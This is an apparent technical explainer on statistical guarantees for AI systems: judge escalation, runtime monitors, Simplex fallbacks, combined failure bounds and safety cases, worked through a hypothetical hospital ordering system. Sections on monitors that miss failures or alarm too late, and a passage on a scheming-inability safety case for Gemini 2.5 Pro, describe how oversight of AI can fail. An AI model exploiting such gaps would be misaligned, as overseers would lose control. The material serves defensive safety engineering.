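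Badshah and colleagues' experiments show a similar effect. Asking the same judge whether its own verdict was correct, with no new evidence, raised the share judged on HotpotQA only from 5% to 7%. Adding search results raised it to 74%. But the share still reached 57% when the results section of the search prompt was left empty, so much of the gain seems to have come from the prompt.

Escalation is also less useful when the next model shares the first one's confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, a cheap model that returns only probabilities for a fixed list of answers. On Jev's most confident errors, three language models gave the same answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, cascades from Jev to one of these models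 were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. The cascades did save money, since the language models cost at least 16 times as much as Jev.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports less overlap in errors for another pairing. GPT-6 misjudged only 15 of the 75 items that Jev misjudged on the JudgeBench benchmark, so escalating from Jev to GPT-6 could have corrected up to 60 errors.

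An error that the first model makes with high confidence never reaches the next stage. If the hospital's confidence score is the share of votes, the order based on a child's weight in pounds gets the highest possible score and goes straight to the ward.

### The person at the end

Most of these guarantees don't cover the decisions people make on escalated cases. Badshah and colleagues' system flags the remaining cases for human review, but their experiments leave those cases out. In the hospital, if the pharmacist gets 2% of the 400 escalated orders wrong, that adds 8 errors to the system's 5 and raises the error rate over all orders from 0.5% to 1.3%.

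The pharmacist's usual error rate may be too low for this calculation because the escalated orders are the hard ones. Jung and colleagues collected several people's judgements on cases from their chatbot experiment. On average, 90% of people chose the majority's preference on cases that the system answered, but only 82% on cases where it abstained.

Experts' time also limits how many cases a system can escalate. Reviewing 400 orders a day at one a minute would take one pharmacist almost seven hours. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models the experts as a queue with limited room, where each escalated case delays the ones behind it. The policy with the lowest expected loss escalates a case when the expected loss from a wrong answer exceeds the loss from escalation, including those delays. If a wrong answer means a loss of 100 units and escalation a loss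 of 5, the system should escalate any answer with less than a 95% chance of being right. If a backlog raises the loss from escalation to 20, the cut-off drops to 80%. When the queue is full, the system has to release every answer.

Saketos and colleagues minimise total cost, assuming that the experts are always right, but do not guarantee an error rate. They also show that a threshold is difficult to check in use, because the system gets feedback on whether its answer was right only when it escalates the case, not when it releases the answer.

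A guarantee calibrated at a fixed threshold also no longer applies if the threshold changes with the backlog. If the hospital calibrated at 0.90 but lowers the threshold to 0.70 on busy nights, the upper limit on its error rate on those nights is 2.7%, even if the orders are no harder than usual. It could keep the threshold at 0.90 and make orders wait until a pharmacist is free, but then some patients would get their drugs late.

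## What can a runtime monitor guarantee?

A confidence threshold determines whether a finished answer is released. But an agent may take fifty steps before it has an answer, and some of those steps, such as sending a message or deleting a file, have consequences of their own. A runtime monitor checks each run, meaning one task from start to finish, while it is under way.

### Rules, scores and drift tests

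Some monitors check whether the sequence of events follows a formal rule. The hospital could require its system to look up a patient's allergies before issuing an order, and have ordinary code check the event log against that rule. The result is exact, and if every order has to pass through the check, the code can block any order that breaks the rule. But the log shows only that the lookup happened, so a model could look up a penicillin allergy, order penicillin anyway, and still pass the check.

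Other monitors use a learned model to score each step. A process reward model, for instance, estimates after each reasoning step how likely the solution is to be right. Such a monitor might catch the penicillin order, along with mistakes nobody wrote a rule for. But its scores can be wrong, and like any verifier, it lets convincing errors through.

Drift tests compare a stream of results with what the engineer expected from the calibration data or a model of the environment. They can reveal that failures have become more common, but not which order is wrong. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a robot's safety certificate still fits its behaviour. The certificate gives every state a number that should not rise on average as the robot moves, so persistent rises are evidence against it. An alarm means that the robot's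 behaviour no longer supports the certificate, not that an accident is coming. The robot can also move towards danger without triggering an alarm if its movements fit the certificate.

A drift test can miss a large change if it tracks the wrong quantity. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that moves left or right along a line. In the agent's model of its world, each move succeeds 65% to 85% of the time. A wind then raises the success rate to 95% for moves to the right and lowers it to 55% for moves to the left. If the agent moves in both directions equally often, its overall success rate is 75%, which is within the model's range, so a monitor that tracks only that rate can't detect the change.

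A monitor that also records the direction of each move can bet against the model. One such bet multiplies the monitor's money by 1.1 when a move to the right succeeds and by 0.4 when it fails. If the model is correct, the expected multiplier is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the money should not grow. With the wind, the money typically grows twentyfold within about 70 moves to the right.

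### Why checking every step causes false alarms

A false alarm is an alarm on a run that would have succeeded. Suppose that on successful runs, each step's score has a 1% chance of falling below the alarm threshold. If the monitor checks 50 steps and their scores are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 39%. If the scores are dependent, the chance could be as low as 1% or as high as 50%.

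Even with a single check, accurate probability scores do not prevent false alarms either. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a verifier correctly assigns a 0.5% chance of success to 99% of runs and a 50% chance to the rest. An engineer who wants at most 1% false alarms might flag every run with a score of 1% or less. This would flag about half of all successful runs, because about half of the successes come from the large low-scoring group.

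An e-process, the running bet that lets a vote stop early, solves the problem of repeated checks. After each step, the monitor computes

M_t = (probability of these scores on a failing run) / (probability of these scores on a successful run)

Suppose each score is either high or low, and scores on the same run are independent. Low scores make up 10% of the scores on successful runs and 40% on failing ones. A low score then multiplies M by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and a high score multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. On a successful run the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.67 = 1, so M behaves like a gambler's money in a series of fair bets, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the run. Two low scores at the start bring M to 16, and a third brings it to 64 and raises the alarm.

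The 5% applies to each run separately. If the hospital's system makes 1,000 successful runs a day, the staff could get 50 false alarms. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing the permitted error among the runs. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a day at 5%, each run gets 0.005%, and M has to reach 20,000. That takes eight low scores in a row instead of three, so detection is slower.

### E-valuator, step by step

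The two probabilities in the ratio are unknown for a real agent, so E-valuator estimates them from past runs, each with step-by-step scores and a label for whether the final output was correct.

1. Split the labelled runs into two halves.
2. On the first half, train a simple classifier for each step t. It takes the scores up to that step and estimates the probability g that the run will succeed.
3. Convert g into the ratio M_t = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π), where π is the share of runs that succeed.
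4. On the second half, take only the successful runs and record the highest value that M reaches in each.
5. Sort these maxima and choose a threshold high enough that, with confidence 1 − δ, at most a share α of all successful runs would ever exceed it.
6. In use, raise an alarm the first time M exceeds the threshold.

With 200 successful runs in the second half, and α and δ both at 5%, the threshold is the fifth-highest maximum. The method needs at least 59 successful runs at those settings. With α at 1%, it needs at least 299, which is also the number of runs without a failure needed to rule out a failure rate of 1%.

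Because the ratio is an estimate, M is not an exact e-process and the limit of 20 is no longer reliable. The guarantee comes from steps 4 and 5, which treat each whole run as one case, much as conformal prediction would. It holds for new runs like those in the calibration data even if the estimate is poor, but the monitor then catches fewer failures.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six datasets of maths problems and general, medical and exam questions. These are the results on HotpotQA with a 40% limit on false alarms:

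| Alarm rule | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, with a version of the theoretical limit | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's score, with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

Only the last two rules stayed within the limit, and E-valuator caught more than twice as many failures as the other. But 40% is a lenient limit, and the verifiers were weak, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70. By these figures, 69% of successful runs and 22% of failing runs finish without an alarm, so finishing without one multiplies a run's odds of success by about 3. If half of all runs succeed, about 76% of the runs without an alarm succeed.

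Stopping runs early also loses some right answers. On MATH, E-valuator saved 16% of the tokens, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%.

### A single threshold

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a monitor needs the ratio. Its monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below one fixed threshold. The threshold is set on labelled runs, using either conformal risk control, which limits false alarms on average over calibration sets, or a stricter version that adds a confidence level.

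The maths experiments monitored Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the MATH problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%, using a process reward model to score each step. Both versions of the threshold kept false alarms within target. E-valuator did too, except on Mistral at the 5% and 10% targets when it used the theoretical limit.

The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. With a 30% target for false alarms, monitors using the process reward model caught over 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions. Monitors using Mistral's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation, caught around half. For harmful text, a detector trained on the same kind of data caught nearly everything, but Llama Guard, a general-purpose detector, caught less than 80% of successful attacks in conversations with people trying to provoke harmful answers.

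The single threshold flagged wrong maths solutions about halfway through, on average. E-valuator caught at least as many but flagged them much later, whereas Sadhuka and colleagues had found that E-valuator, their method, was usually faster than a calibrated threshold. Part of the disagreement may arise because Schirmer and colleagues averaged delay only over the failures that a monitor caught, which makes a monitor look slower if it also catches failures that become visible late.

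### Learning the rules from past runs

In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a monitor from conditions on the event log, such as whether the agent has repeated a failed action at least eight times in the last 50 steps. They searched 5,356 candidate conditions for combinations that separated successes from failures in 180 runs of a small coding agent, Ministral 3 8B. The search produced seven rules. If any rule applies at a step, the evidence rises by about 6.5%, and otherwise it falls by about 23%. The monitor stops the run when the evidence reaches 100.

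On another 120 tasks, the agent would have failed 98 times without the monitor. The monitor stopped 29 of those runs (30%) and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded (14%). It reduced token use by 34%, but only 22% of the runs it didn't stop succeeded, compared with 18% of all runs without a monitor.

With a threshold of 100, the betting alone allows a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the design allows a further 10% for successful runs on which the rules apply unusually often. The observed rate of 14% is imprecise because it comes from only 22 successful runs (95% interval 3% to 35%).

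In two of the stopped runs, at least one rule applied at every step, so the evidence was identical in both. One agent was repeating an edit that could not work because the text it wanted to replace was not in the file. The other had already made the right change and would have succeeded.

### Missed failures

Most guarantees for runtime monitors limit only false alarms. A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies any such guarantee, even though it misses every failure. Missed failures matter more in a safety-critical system because they can injure someone, whereas a false alarm wastes time or money.

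To limit misses, the engineer has to calibrate on failures instead of successes. Schirmer and colleagues do this by choosing the least sensitive threshold at which the monitor misses few enough of the labelled failures. In their maths experiments, the miss rate stayed within its target, but a low target led to many false alarms, especially for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Sadhuka and colleagues point out that E-valuator can limit misses if the engineer swaps the two hypotheses. The monitor then assumes the run will fail and clears it only when the evidence of success is strong enough. In the example with high and low scores, a high score now multiplies the evidence by 1.5 and a low one divides it by 4. Clearing a run takes at least eight high scores, and at most 5% of failing runs would ever be cleared. The system has to hold back any action that could do harm until the monitor clears the run.

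Chen and colleagues prove limits on the rates of false alarms and misses, but the limits are weak for an experiment of this size. With the 34 successes and 146 failures in the training data, their simplified formula gives limits of at best about 36% for false alarms and 73% for misses, each with 95% confidence. The exact formula gives tighter limits. Their settings also allow for the possibility that the rules may seldom apply on up to 60% of failing runs.

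Labelled failures become harder to find as the system improves. Like a cascade of verifiers, a monitor must catch 299 out of 299 real failures to show with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1% of failures. If the hospital's system gets one order in 1,000 wrong, reviewers must check about 299,000 orders to find that many.

The limit also applies only to failures like those in the calibration data. If the monitor misses 1% of familiar failures, and one real failure in ten is of a new kind that it never flags, it misses 10.9% of all failures. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that nobody can list in advance all the ways an agent might fail, so testing alone cannot provide enough assurance.

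### Alarms that come too late

Evidence takes time to build up. In the example with high and low scores, the ratio takes an average of about 12 steps to reach 20 on a failing run. The coding monitor can't stop a run before step 73, even if a rule applies at every step, because growth of 6.5% per step takes that long to reach 100. This monitor also acts only after the tool call that triggered the alarm has finished.

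The delay is similar for a drift test on the hospital's wards. Suppose nurses and pharmacists normally correct 1% of orders, and the monitor tests for a rise to 3%. Each correction multiplies the evidence by 3, and each order without one multiplies it by 0.98. If the rate does rise to 3%, the evidence takes roughly 260 orders to reach 20, and by then staff have corrected about eight orders. Errors that nobody notices don't add to the evidence.

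The engineer can make the monitor more sensitive early on, but only by accepting more false alarms. In one of Cao and colleagues' schedules for a 400-step run with a nominal false-alarm limit of 5%, the threshold starts at about 7 and rises to 20, which raises the guaranteed limit to 13.6%. They show that no fixed schedule that dips below 20 can keep the 5% guarantee for every possible evidence process.

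For an irreversible action, the useful detection rate is the share of failures that the monitor flags before the action happens. If a monitor eventually catches 90% of failures but only 40% before the agent sends its first email, it protects the recipients from only 40% of them. The engineer can have each irreversible action checked before the system takes it, or have the system hold all such actions until the monitor has cleared the whole run. The hospital's second model takes the first approach by checking an order before the ward receives it.

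### Handing over to a verified fallback

The Simplex architecture, a design from control engineering, doesn't depend on recognising every kind of failure. A complex, unverified controller runs the system most of the time, and a switch hands control to a simple, verified one before the system reaches a state from which the simple controller couldn't recover it. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose complex controller has a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

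The switching rule depends on which states are recoverable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if it is safe and the fallback can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. Suppose a delivery robot with a top speed of 2 metres per second is approaching a staircase, and its fallback is to brake at 1 metre per second squared. At top speed, the robot needs 2²/2 = 2 metres to stop. If the switch checks the distance every tenth of a second, the robot can travel 0.2 metres between checks, so the fallback must take over once the staircase is less than 2.2 metres away.

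The design is safe if four conditions hold.

1. The fallback keeps the system safe from every state that the engineer has classed as recoverable.
2. The system starts in one of those states.
3. The switch hands over control before the system leaves them, allowing for the time between checks and any delay in switching.
4. The sensors, the switch and the fallback all work. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller.

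When these conditions hold, the complex controller can output anything without causing an accident, so the engineer doesn't need to know its failure rate or estimate how its errors correlate. But the conditions can fail. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the robot needs 4 metres to stop and falls down the stairs. A faulty distance sensor has the same effect, because the switch also relies on it.

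Engineers disagree on how much they must prove about the fallback beforehand. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one approach that puts most of the verification work into the fallback and the switch, and another that assumes nothing about the fallback. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) take the second approach in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replacing advance verification with checks during operation. They prove that their design is safe and use it to prevent collisions in simulated groups of F-16s whose neural network controllers sometimes output unsafe commands. The checks still require a way to predict where a command would take the aircraft.

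Often no such prediction is possible for a language-model agent, because no equation of motion describes what happens after it edits a database. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting methods like Simplex to failures caused by faulty reasoning as an open question. Designers also need a new switching rule for each use, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes is true even for physical systems.

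The fallback also needs enough capacity. The hospital's fallback is manual drafting, which is safe only if patients still get their drugs on time. At 1,000 orders a day and five minutes per order, drafting every order manually takes about three and a half hours of work per hour. Four people therefore have to be available whenever the monitor might raise an alarm, including at night.

Simplex is easier to apply where the engineer can define a recoverable state in ordinary code. Suppose an agent moves patient records from an old database to a new one. Stopping it halfway could leave some records in neither database. But the system is recoverable as long as the old database is complete, so a few lines of code can block every deletion from it until each record matches its copy. If the agent corrupts the new database, the fallback deletes it and starts again. But no fallback can recall an email,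 so the agent should not have permission to send one.

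## How can the parts be combined into one bound for the whole system?

An engineer who has tested a generator, a verifier and a monitor separately has three failure rates but needs one for the whole system. How the rates combine depends on whether the system fails when any part fails or only when all parts fail.

### Steps that must all succeed

If a single failure is enough to make the system fail, the system's failure rate is at most the sum of the parts' failure rates. This is the union bound. It doesn't require independence, because adding the rates counts a run with two failures twice, so the sum can only be too high. (For cascades like those of Sun and colleagues, where at most one stage answers each query, the sum is exact.)

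*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* applies the bound to a care-home robot directed by a language model. The robot's plan must match the caregiver's instructions, it must be in the kind of surroundings it is certified for, and its movements must be safe. If each of these three layers fails on 1% of runs, the union bound on the robot's failure rate is 3%, and assuming independence lowers it only to 2.97%. If the three layers always fail on the same runs, the true rate is 1%. Shared failures therefore make a system that needs every layer to work more reliable than the independence calculation predicts.

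The paper also gives a tighter bound that subtracts the probability of each pair of layers failing together, but it is invalid as printed. If all three layers fail on the same 1% of runs, it gives 3% − 3% = 0, although the robot fails on 1% of runs. Subtracting only two of the three pairwise probabilities always gives a valid bound, and here it gives the correct 3% − 2% = 1%.

An exact figure comes from the chain rule:

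P(all succeed) = P(1 succeeds) × P(2 succeeds, given that 1 did) × P(3 succeeds, given that 1 and 2 did)

This multiplication is valid however the failures are related, because it uses each layer's success rate on the runs where the earlier layers succeeded.

### Layers that must all fail

A verifier and a monitor back each other up, so a wrong order gets through only if both miss it. Every error that all the layers miss is also an error that the best layer misses. If layer i misses a share q_i of errors, then

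P(all layers miss an error) ≤ the smallest of q_1, …, q_k

If the engineer doesn't know how the layers' misses overlap, she can guarantee only that a stack of layers misses no more errors than its best layer. This limit is called the Fréchet bound. For example, three layers that each miss 1% of errors might together miss anywhere from none to 1%.

The product rule multiplies the three rates to get one in a million. To justify that figure, she would have to show that each layer misses the same share of the errors the other layers missed as it does of all errors. Butler and Finelli's objection to multiplying the failure rates of program versions also applies here.

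Measuring even two of the layers together helps. If 0.2% of errors get past both the verifier and the monitor, adding a third layer cannot raise the combined miss rate above 0.2%.

### The hospital's orders

Suppose the hospital's monitor now also checks each accepted order against the patient's chart and can stop it. The generator gets 2% of orders wrong. In separate tests with planted errors, the verifier missed 5% and the monitor missed 10%. The hospital then runs the whole system on 20,000 real orders, and pharmacists check every draft.

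| | Separate tests | Test on real orders |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 2% | 400 of 20,000 (2%) |
| Errors the verifier misses | 5% | 60 of 400 (15%) |
| Errors the monitor misses | 10% | 30 of the 60 that passed the verifier (50%) |
| Wrong orders that get through | 0.01%, by the product rule | 30 of 20,000 (0.15%) |

At 1,000 orders a day, the product rule predicts one wrong order every ten days, but the measured rate is 15 every ten days. The 95% upper limit on the rate is 0.20% of orders, or 20 every ten days, which is about 20 times the product rule's prediction.

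Correlation can't be the only cause. Even if the monitor missed every error that the verifier missed, a verifier that misses 5% of errors would let them through in only 0.1% of orders (2% × 5%). The measured rate is higher because the verifier misses real errors three times as often as planted ones, which is why Han advised testing verifiers on the generator's own errors. The monitor then misses half of the errors that reach it, five times its rate on planted errors. Correlation probably contributes here, since an error plausible enough to pass the verifier is likely to pass the monitor as well.

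The engineer can get a defensible figure in two ways. The simpler is to count the wrong orders that get through the whole system, as in the last row. The other is to measure each layer on the errors that reach it, then use the chain rule to multiply the resulting rates. For an upper limit, she can set a 98.3% confidence limit on each of the three rates. By the union bound, the chance that any limit is wrong is then at most 5%. The limits are about 2.2%, 19% and 64%, so the upper limit for the whole system is their product, 0.27%.

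That bound is looser than 0.20%, mainly because only 60 errors reached the monitor. But she can tell from the separate rates that the monitor is the weakest part, which she couldn't learn from the overall count.

Both methods depend on the pharmacists' verdicts. If the pharmacists check drafts only against the patient's record, they will approve a dose based on a weight recorded in pounds, and neither figure will include that error.

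### The beta-factor model

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for oil platforms face the same problem with redundant valves and detectors. They often use the beta-factor model, which Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, describe. It assumes that a share β of each component's failures have a cause that also disables the others, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each of two components fails with probability q, then

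P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

When failures are rare, the first term is much larger than the second. Adding a second component can then reduce the failure rate by a factor of at most about 1/β, however small q is.

Designers often get β from a checklist in IEC 61508, the standard that defines safety integrity levels. The checklist has about 40 yes-or-no questions on factors such as physical separation, differences in technology, maintenance procedures and staff training. The score sets β between 0.5% and 5% for the logic unit, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves.

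Hauge and colleagues checked assumptions of this kind against about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations, looking for components that had failed from the same cause at about the same time. For example, an operator might miscalibrate every transmitter on a tank in the same way. They proposed values of β between 11% and 20%, depending on the equipment, where an industry handbook had used 5% to 7%. For gas detectors, β rose from 7% to 15%. If each detector in a pair fails on 1% of demands, this change raises the estimated chance that both fail from 0.08% to 0.16%, compared with 0.01% if failures were independent. The number of shared failures also varied greatly between installations, so an average β may be badly wrong for a particular site.

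The checklist doesn't work for language models, because physical separation and room temperature don't affect whether two models misread the same note, so the engineer has to measure the overlap herself. In the hospital's test, the monitor missed 50% of the errors that the verifier missed. In the earlier example of eleven votes, a second call was wrong 62% of the time when the first was wrong. Both figures are far above the checklist's maximum of 10%.

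### When one channel may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) identifies a case in which multiplying is valid. The case came from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could credibly claim that it has no faults. Its target was to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so much simpler that it might have no design faults.

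Littlewood and Rushby therefore describe the complex channel, A, by its probability of failing on a random demand, p_A. They describe the simple channel, B, by the probability that it is imperfect, p_B, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. The argument has three steps.

1. The system can fail on a demand only if A fails on it and B is imperfect.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does.
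3. Whether B is imperfect is a fact about B as a whole and is the same for every demand. If A fails on a particular demand, that may be a sign that the demand is hard, but it doesn't make B any more likely to be imperfect.

The probability that the system fails is therefore at most p_A × p_B. Step 3 does not hold for two ordinary channels, because a hard demand makes both more likely to fail. This is why Littlewood and Miller's formula for two versions includes a covariance.

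The result holds only if each channel can make the system safe on its own. B must also be simple enough, or verified thoroughly enough, for a claim of perfection to be credible. Perfection must mean that B never fails in a way that matters for safety. A proof that B meets its specification is good evidence of this but isn't enough, because the specification may be wrong.

The channels must also share as little as possible. Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and evidence about one channel can affect beliefs about the other. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the assessor should wonder whether B's developers misunderstood it too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, a later paper, call this the remaining problem. Littlewood and Rushby deal with it by adding a term C, the probability of a fault common to both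 channels, and assuming that such a fault would make the system fail every time:

P(system fails) ≤ C + P_A × P_B

Here P_A and P_B are the assessor's own probabilities that A fails and that B is imperfect. The paper's example uses 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for P_A and 10⁻² for P_B, which gives 2 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 50,000. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would reduce the product to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000 because C would still be 10⁻⁵. For similar reasons, British assessors commonly reject claims that any system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵.

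Another version works with confidence levels. If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, she can be 85% confident that the system's failure rate is below 10⁻⁸. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Adding the doubts is the union bound again, so her two beliefs don't have to be independent. But a 15% doubt is large for a claimed failure rate of one in 100 million.

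The hospital could use ordinary code as channel B. Suppose the code blocks any order above the maximum dose for the patient's weight, and has a 1% chance of containing a fault. If the rest of the system would let through such an overdose on 1 order in 1,000, the product is 1 in 100,000. But the code and the models read the same weight. If a wrong weight hides an overdose on 1 order in 10,000, the hospital has to add that rate, for a total of 11 in 100,000. Taking the weight directly from the ward's scales would remove most of that added rate. A second language model could not serve as channel B, because nobody could credibly claim that it never makes a mistake.

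Even a perfect monitor can do harm if it checks the wrong thing. Littlewood and Rushby describe a monitor that worked exactly as specified on an American Airlines Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in May 1997. The monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, which blanked the main instrument displays while the pilots were trying to recover.

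ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers three arrangements, one of which is guarding an AI system with conventional safety functions. A more detailed specification, TS 22440, is in preparation. According to ISO/IEC's project record, comments on the draft of the part containing examples closed in April 2026.

### Statistical claims in a safety case

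A safety case is the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, and it connects claims to evidence. A failure bound can be both a claim supported by test results and evidence for the broader claim that the system is safe enough.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support system that handles billing disputes. The company accepts a particular version only if the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious failures is below 2.5% per conversation for a stated population of customers. Serious failures might include wrong billing advice or disclosure of private account details. The decision holds for a stated period, as long as any changes stay within stated limits. If the conversations are independent, 119 without a serious failure would be enough to accept the version.

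The hospital's claim could be that, for its current mix of orders and with version 7 of the system, at most 0.21% of orders are wrong and get through, with 95% confidence. Three supporting claims connect the test to this figure, and each needs its own evidence:

- The 20,000 orders were a random sample of real ones. The sampling records can show this.
- The pharmacists recognised wrong orders. A second group could recheck some of them using the patients and the scales, because, as Zhao notes, agreement between judges can't reveal a bias that they share.
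- The system in use is the one that the hospital tested. A record of every model, prompt and setting can show this.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows how much can go wrong in a safety argument before any statistics are applied. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. It reasoned that a model would need both awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause such harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

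Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They found no definition of "severe harm" and could not tell whether "the model" included its tools, memory and safeguards. They also questioned the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. Showing that the model lacks stealth doesn't rule out harm by routes that don't require it, so the probability of harm by those routes has to be a separate term in the bound, like C.

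The reviewers also asked how long the case would remain valid. It relies on the model lacking certain abilities, including situational awareness, which the developer is working to improve because it makes a model more useful. The reviewers recommended stating what observed behaviour would invalidate the case.

### What to test again after a change

According to Zhao, the tested configuration includes the model's weights, the system prompt, the sampling settings, document retrieval, filters, caching and routing. A change to any of these can alter the failure rate. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older model, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. When the model changes, the structure of the three-layer argument for the care-home robot still applies, but according to the paper that presents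 it, the engineer has to estimate every probability again from new runs.

How much the hospital has to repeat depends on what changed, provided that it kept the notes, charts, drafts and verdicts from its test.

| What changed | What the hospital can reuse | What it has to do again |
|---|---|---|
| Model or prompt that writes the drafts | Notes and charts, and verdicts on any drafts that come out the same | Generate all drafts, have pharmacists check the new ones, and run the verifier and monitor on them |
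| Verifier | Drafts and pharmacists' verdicts | Run the verifier on every draft and the monitor on every draft it accepts |
| Monitor | Drafts and both sets of verdicts | Run the monitor on every accepted draft |
| Mix of orders, such as a new children's ward | Results for the kinds of order already tested | Sample and check the new kind, then recalculate the overall rate |
| Definition of a wrong order | Drafts and the decisions of the verifier and monitor | Have pharmacists judge the drafts again |

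A new generator requires the most work because it can make new kinds of error. The verifier's 15% miss rate applied to the old generator's errors, and Iyengar's results on programming tasks suggest that a stronger generator's errors may be harder to catch.

The smallest repeat test that could support the 0.21% limit has 1,426 orders and allows no failures. A new version that was just as good as the old one, with a true failure rate of 0.15%, would fail that test 88% of the time, so the hospital would need a larger test.

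Comparing versions directly takes less work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* includes such comparisons in its pattern for handling model updates. The hospital could run the new prompt on the 20,000 stored notes and use ordinary code to find the orders that differ from the old ones. If 3% differ, pharmacists check only 600 drafts, which takes ten hours at one a minute, and the hospital still gets a failure count for all 20,000. This works only if the stored notes still resemble current ones and nobody used them to develop the new prompt. Otherwise the hospital needs a fresh sample.

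To detect unannounced updates by an outside provider, the hospital could run a fixed set of stored notes through the model every night and look for changes in the drafts. Drafts can vary even when the model hasn't changed, so the hospital would first have to measure how much they normally differ from night to night.
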